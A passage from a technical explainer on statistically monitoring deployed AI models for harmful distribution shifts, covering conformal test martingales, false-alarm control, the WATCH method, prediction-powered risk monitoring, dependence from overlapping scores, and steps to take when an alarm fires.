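which gives m = 69 days. The next table adds calibration noise, assuming that it is the same before and after the fall, and clustering as in the two-state chain.

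| Misses | Test days needed without calibration noise | Test days needed with 199 calibration days |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 69 | 97 |
| Clustered, with five times the variance | 345 | No window is long enough |

In the last case, calibration noise alone has a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. Even with an endless test window, the operator would detect the fall only about two times in three, because it would look the same as a limit that was set too low by chance. If the calibration and test windows were equally long, each would need to be about 630 days. All these figures are for a single test at the end of the window. An operator who tests every week and stops at the first rejection will get more false alarms.

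Counting misses is a slow way to detect a change because it ignores how far each day lies from the centre. If counts are normally distributed, coverage falls to 80% when the level rises by about 19 flags, or 8%. An operator who compared the average of the new days with the average of the 199 calibration days would detect that rise 80% of the time after 11 independent days. The coverage check would need 97 to do the same. It is still useful for checking whether the band's stated 90% is accurate, including when the spread has changed but the average hasn't.

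## Raising alarms over many days

A band with a daily false-alarm chance of α keeps producing false alarms for as long as it runs. At α = 10%, the chat service gets about 36 false alarms a year. At α = 0.5%, the lowest value its 199 calibration days allow, it still has an 84% chance of at least one in a year if days are independent.

The obvious remedy, splitting a total error budget over all future days, can soon leave the band unable to raise an alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) considers a split that gives the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i². With a total budget of 5%, the third day's share is 0.34%. This is below the 0.5% minimum, so the band could never raise an alarm from the third day on.

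### Which false alarms to limit

The operator can control the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time until one, or the share of alarms that are false. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the first two exclude each other. If a monitor has some chance of never raising a false alarm, its average time to one is infinite.

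A long average time to a false alarm can also hide a high chance of an early one. If a rule raises a false alarm on the first day half the time, and otherwise after two years, the average is about one year. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also limit the chance of a false alarm within the first m days to m/γ, where γ is the guaranteed average in days. With γ = 365, that chance is at most about 8% in the first month.

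Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits a monitor whose alarms lead to drastic action, such as withdrawing a model. For a dashboard that runs for years, one false alarm a year is usually tolerable, and setting a minimum average time between false alarms lets the monitor detect changes sooner.

When a team watches many metrics, the share of alarms that are false matters. Twenty daily bands at α = 0.5% produce about 36 false alarms a year. If the service has five real faults that year, and each causes one alarm, nearly nine alarms in ten are false. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends two procedures for this case, SAFFRON and e-BH. e-BH uses e-values, which are nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. With 20 metrics and a target of 10% false alarms,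 e-BH raises an alarm for a single metric if its e-value reaches 200, or for four metrics together if each reaches 50.

### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale produces such a number by combining the evidence of many days. The literature describes it as a bet against exchangeability.

1. Rank each day's score among all scores so far and compute the randomised p-value. The calibration set grows by one day at a time.
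2. Choose a number ε between 0 and 1 and compute the factor εp^(ε−1), which is large when p is small.
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by each day's factor.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the wealth unchanged, a p-value near 1 halves it, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Two days in a row with a p-value of 0.01 raise the wealth from 1 to 25, above the threshold of 20 for α = 5%.

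If the days are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform. Given the values up to today but not their order, every order is equally likely. Today's rank is therefore independent of the order of the earlier days, and the earlier p-values depend only on that order. The factor averages 1 over a uniform p-value, because the integral of εp^(ε−1) from 0 to 1 is 1. The bet is therefore fair, and the running product of the factors is a martingale.

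Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. Suppose the operator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. In a fair game, no stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above 1. The expected wealth is also at least 20 times the chance of ever stopping, so that chance is at most 1/20.

The limit also holds for the ordinary p-value, which uses no random number, because it is never smaller than the randomised one. If the chat service's flags double from one day to the next, the first day has a p-value of 1/200, which multiplies the wealth by 7.1. The second has a p-value of at most 2/201, which multiplies it by at least 5.0. If the wealth starts at 1, the alarm comes on the second day.

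*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) compared such martingales with detectors that have approximate knowledge of the data before and after the change. At equal false-alarm levels, the average detection delays were similar.

### Why late changes take longer to detect

The bet is fair on average, but only because of rare large wins. With ε = 0.5, wealth falls by about 18% on a typical day without a change. After a year of such days it is around 10⁻³¹, and reaching 20 would take 46 days with a p-value of 0.01, compared with two days at the start of monitoring. A lasting 15% rise in the chat service's flags would take about six days to detect if it came at the start, but about five months if it came a year later, and longer still because the new days enter the ranking.

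Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this can happen even with an ideal bet. In their example, the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change, however long that time is. They fix this by starting a new bet every day and adding up the wealth of all the bets, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights sum to at most 1, the threshold 1/α still limits the chance of any false alarm to α. If every weight is 1, the average time to a false alarm is at least as long as the threshold. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change or of the threshold. In simulations where the mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350.

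Older detectors already contain a form of restart. The CUSUM version of the martingale divides today's wealth by its lowest past value, and the Shiryaev–Roberts version sums the ratios of today's wealth to each past value. With a single fixed bet, the CUSUM ratio equals the wealth from restarting at the best past time. Restarting helps more when the operator mixes several bets, because a long ordinary period shifts the mixture's wealth towards the smallest bets.

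For the chat service, how much sooner a CUSUM detects a rise than a single band does depends on the score. The band at α = 0.5% gives one false alarm in 200 days on average and detects a 15% rise after about 11 days. A CUSUM with ε = 0.5 and a threshold of 200 also takes about 11 days if it ranks absolute distances, but six or seven if it ranks signed distances and so bets only on rises. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas derive a limit for long records, equal to the logarithm of the threshold divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell the new distribution from the old. Here the limit is five days. For a 10% rise, the band takes 30 days and the formula gives 11, so accumulating evidence is most useful for moderate, lasting changes.

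### Growing and fixed calibration sets

The proof that the p-values are independent requires the calibration set to grow. If the operator ranks every new day against the same 199 scores, each p-value is still uniform on its own, but they all share that set's sampling error. When the 199 scores happen to be low, every later p-value tends to be too small, and the wealth can grow without any change in the service.

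How much this matters depends on the bet. With ε = 0.9, the wealth falls by only about 0.5% a day on ordinary days, so a slightly unlucky calibration set can make it grow instead. A rough calculation that assumes independent days suggests that this happens with about one in five calibration sets of 199 scores, and a false alarm is then certain in the long run. With ε = 0.5, the wealth falls so much faster that this is practically impossible, although Ville's inequality no longer applies exactly.

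Like the daily band, a growing set gradually absorbs a change. This does little harm if the alarm comes within days, but a change that the martingale misses at first becomes harder to detect.

### Testing for harm instead of change

A conformal martingale tests for any change, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether a model's risk, its average loss, has risen by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. Like MAPIE's risk monitor, their test raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit for the risk since deployment exceeds an upper limit for the original risk plus the tolerance. Their test averages the risk since deployment over the whole period. The lower limit has to be valid at all times at once so that the operator can check it every day. A false alarm can occur only if one of the two limits is wrong, so the probability of ever raising one is at most the sum of their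 error rates.

They require bounded losses and independent observations but allow the distribution to drift in any way after deployment. In one experiment, they trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested for a 10-point rise in its error rate under several kinds of distortion. Only shifting the digits sideways was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In another, they added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored prediction sets with a tolerance of five points. Only the thickest fog consistently raised an alarm.

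For the flagged-output rate, the loss is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 otherwise. The simplest confidence limit, Hoeffding's, does not account for how rare flags are. With 40 million independent conversations, it would add 0.02 percentage points to a rate of 0.12%, about 20 times as much as a limit that uses the small variance. But conversations on the same day are not independent. With 199 daily rates as the observations instead, Hoeffding's limit adds nearly 10 percentage points, which makes the method useless unless the operator can assume that daily rates stay far below 100%.

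The average since deployment also reacts slowly. After an ordinary year, a 15% rise takes half a year to lift that average by 5%. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change-detection problem, with an expected delay that is shorter for larger rises in risk.

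### WATCH

Prinster and colleagues keep the martingale but change what it tests. Their method, WATCH, runs two martingales. One tracks only the inputs, such as the patients' ages in the sepsis example. When its wealth passes a threshold, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration scores by estimated likelihood ratios. The second, main martingale then bets on the weighted p-values. If only the inputs have changed and the weights are right, these p-values remain uniform and the main martingale stays low.

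In one test on medical spending data, the inputs shifted after 500 of 3,000 observations in a way that made prediction easier. The standard martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had improved, while WATCH's weighted martingale did not. On photographs with three levels of brightness distortion, the standard martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level and WATCH only at the most severe.

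For harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, they compared detection delays with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking. The table gives average delays, measured in observations, over 200 runs.

| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of any false alarm | Risk tracking, same limit | WATCH, 20,000 steps to a false alarm | Risk tracking, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
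| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The large advantage under the first criterion mostly disappears under the second, and on the bicycle hire data there is no difference. The bets would also need changing for daily data. Each bet can raise the wealth by at most 50%, so even a complete breakdown takes 12 observations to reach a threshold of 100. That delay is negligible when each observation is a single patient, but with daily rates it is nearly two weeks.

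The pair of martingales also gives a rough diagnosis. If only the input martingale rises, the change is probably benign. If both rise, the inputs have moved too far for reweighting. If only the main one rises, the outcomes have changed for the same inputs. A new grader also changes outcomes for the same inputs, so WATCH can't distinguish it from a worse model. The input martingale may also stay low because there is too little data.

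Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem after first publishing it. The weighted p-values are independent only if the next observation may depend on past values but not on their order. That holds for the input shifts they study, but not for a daily rate where today's value depends on yesterday's. To save computation, WATCH also keeps the calibration set fixed once reweighting begins, so the later p-values share that set and the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

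### Few human labels and many automatic ones

An automatic grader can judge every reply but makes mistakes, while people can review only a few. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use both kinds of verdict in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. In its simplest form, their estimate is the automatic rate on the unreviewed items plus the average difference between human and automatic verdicts on the reviewed ones.

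Suppose the chat service's grader flags 0.12% of conversations over a month, and people review a random sample of 30,000. The grader flags 36 of these and the reviewers flag 30, including 27 that the grader also flags. Since the grader flags 6 more than the reviewers, the corrected rate is 0.12% − 6/30,000, or 0.10%. Its standard error is about 0.012 percentage points, compared with 0.018 for an estimate from the reviewers' verdicts alone.

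The correction makes the estimate unbiased however bad the grader is, so the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the grader's quality. The estimate also stays unbiased when the grader changes, because every period has its own human labels. A poor grader only makes the estimate noisier, and Zhang and colleagues reduce its influence by giving the automatic verdicts more weight when they have recently matched the human ones well.

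In the language-model experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice questions that became harder at step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 automatic ones. The running risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm around step 500, compared with 530 for the true labels alone. The alarm came sooner with a better judge, on average at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. These gains are modest, and the default limit on the chance of a false alarm was a lenient 25%.

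*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) applies the same correction to bets like those above and also chooses which items are most worth a human label.

### Overlapping labels and false alarms

All these guarantees fail if the scores depend on one another in ways the method doesn't allow for. In October 2026, Han and colleagues measured how severe this failure can be for models that forecast the next 96 values of a series at every step. A filter corrects each forecast using past errors, and a conformal martingale monitors the same errors so that it can intervene if the corrections go wrong.

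Consecutive forecasts cover almost the same stretch of time, so the true values used to score them share 95 of 96 entries. To isolate the effect of this overlap, Han and colleagues simulated 60 runs of 20,000 steps in which nothing changed and the monitor knew the true distribution of the errors. When every forecast had fresh noise, the wealth reached 20 in 2 or 3 runs, depending on the random numbers used to break ties. By Ville's inequality, the expected number is at most 3. When the forecasts shared noise in the same way that overlapping labels do, the wealth reached 20 in 58 or 59 runs. With a filter that was still learning, overlap raised the number of runs from 1 or 2 to 54 or 55.

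Overlapping scores are provably not exchangeable. If each score is the sum of m independent terms and the window moves one step at a time, scores k steps apart have correlation (m − k)/m. Keeping only every 96th score removes the overlap, so Ville's inequality holds again for a monitor that knows the true distribution. In the simulation, these spaced scores crossed the threshold in 0.9% of cases, compared with 73.5% for the same number of consecutive scores.

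Results were worse on real data, in tests of three forecasting models on five series covering transformer temperatures, weather, electricity use and traffic. The wealth reached 20 in all 180 runs, whereas at most 9 would be expected to do so if the scores were exchangeable. The errors of the uncorrected models also crossed the threshold in all 45 runs, so the filter was not the only cause. Spacing the scores reduced crossings from about two thirds of cases to 3% or 4%. On the weather series, however, 13% to 19% of the spaced sequences still crossed, so overlap was not the only form of dependence there.

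A stricter threshold did not help, as the wealth crossed even a threshold of one million in all 90 re-examined runs. The size of the bet mattered more. The wealth crossed in all 90 runs with ε = 0.9, in 43 with ε = 0.5, and in only 5 with ε = 0.1. However, a bet with ε = 0.1 shrinks the wealth on every p-value above 0.077. By the time a real change came, the wealth would have been far too small to recover within the 960 steps considered.

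The filter also hid real changes. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change and ran a restarting detector for 960 steps. The detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when applied to the frozen model's errors, and in none when applied to the adapting filter's errors. It raised no alarm in any of the 45 matching runs without a change. A detector that used every 96th score over the whole remaining period found 43 of 45 changes, but also raised false alarms in 8 of 45 unchanged runs.

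False alarms also did damage, because each one triggered an automatic response that made the filter revise its estimates more readily. With immediate feedback, the filter's errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs. Removing one part of the response, a sudden fourfold increase in the filter's uncertainty estimate, reduced this to one run. An alarm that only notifies a person is much safer while the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

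### Rolling averages and runs of bad days

Many dashboards show a seven-day average and update it daily. Consecutive averages share six of their seven days, so their correlation is 6/7 even if the days are independent. A single bad day stays in the average for a week. If it keeps the p-value at 0.01 on all seven days, a bet with ε = 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 5⁷, or about 78,000, even though only one day was bad.

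The operator can still plot the rolling average, but should bet on daily rates or on separate weeks. Betting on separate weeks is slow, because with 26 past weeks the wealth typically takes three weeks to reach 20, even if each of the three is worse than all 26.

Daily rates can be dependent even though they don't overlap. In the two-state chain used earlier, 70% of misses follow another miss although the service never changes. With ε = 0.5, a typical miss multiplies the wealth by 2.6, so a run of six or seven misses takes a CUSUM past a threshold of 365. The chain produces between one and two such runs a year, more than the one false alarm a year that the guarantee would allow. Such runs would almost never occur if days were independent. An operator with clustered misses should therefore bet on the errors of a forecast that removes most of the dependence, and treat the stated false-alarm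 limit as approximate.

### The case for ordinary hypothesis tests

In a June 2025 position paper, Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor AI with two-sample tests, which compare data from before and after deployment. They cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. In their scheme, the monitoring team first tests whether the data have changed. If the test detects a change, the team tests whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful margin, then looks for the patients most affected.

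They object to conformal monitoring because exchangeability is fragile in healthcare, where data from the same period, hospital or treatment are correlated. They also say that its signal appears only after prediction sets have grown, and that it neither distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the outcomes nor identifies the patients affected.

Han and colleagues' results confirm the first objection, but it applies equally to their own proposal. Their tests assume that the data within each period are independent and identically distributed, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. If the two periods also have the same distribution, as the null hypothesis states, all the data together are exchangeable. They acknowledge that dependence over time remains to be addressed.

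The other objections apply only to some conformal methods. A martingale is updated with each score as it arrives and doesn't depend on prediction sets growing. WATCH separates changes in inputs from changes in outcomes, at least roughly, and an operator can run a separate band for each group of patients or type of request. Repeating a two-sample test also brings back the problem of daily alarms. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed an ordinary 90% confidence limit as up to 1,000 observations arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

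The second test that Dolin and colleagues propose is the stronger part of their proposal, because it checks whether performance has become unacceptably worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas check for the same thing with a test that can be run daily. Dolin and colleagues limit their argument to predictive models and leave language models to later work.

### What to do on an alarm

Suppose the wealth passes its threshold after a week in which the chat service averaged 290 flags a day instead of 240. The model is only one possible cause, and the others are quicker to check.

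1. **Grader.** Run the current grader on stored replies from an ordinary day. If it now flags about 290 where it used to flag 240, the measurement has changed. At MagicSchool, this check would have explained the sudden fall in the pass rate within minutes.
2. **Sample and mix.** Confirm that the sampling rule and the volume are the same as before, then compute the standardised rate. If it is still near its old level, users are asking for different things.
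3. **Release log.** Look for a new model version, system prompt or safeguard in the days before the rise. The alarm usually comes some days after the change, so the search should start where the wealth was last at its lowest.
4. **Replies.** Have people read a sample of flagged replies from before and after the rise, separately for each type of request.

If the first three checks find nothing, a fault in the model becomes more plausible. However, a provider can change a hosted model without the change appearing in the operator's log. Replaying a fixed set of prompts and comparing the new replies with stored ones can reveal such a change.

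After finding the cause of an alarm, the operator resets the wealth to 1 and starts betting again, with a new calibration set if the change is permanent. Each restart adds another chance α of a false alarm. A service that restarts after each of six releases a year at α = 5% can have up to a 30% chance of at least one false alarm that year.
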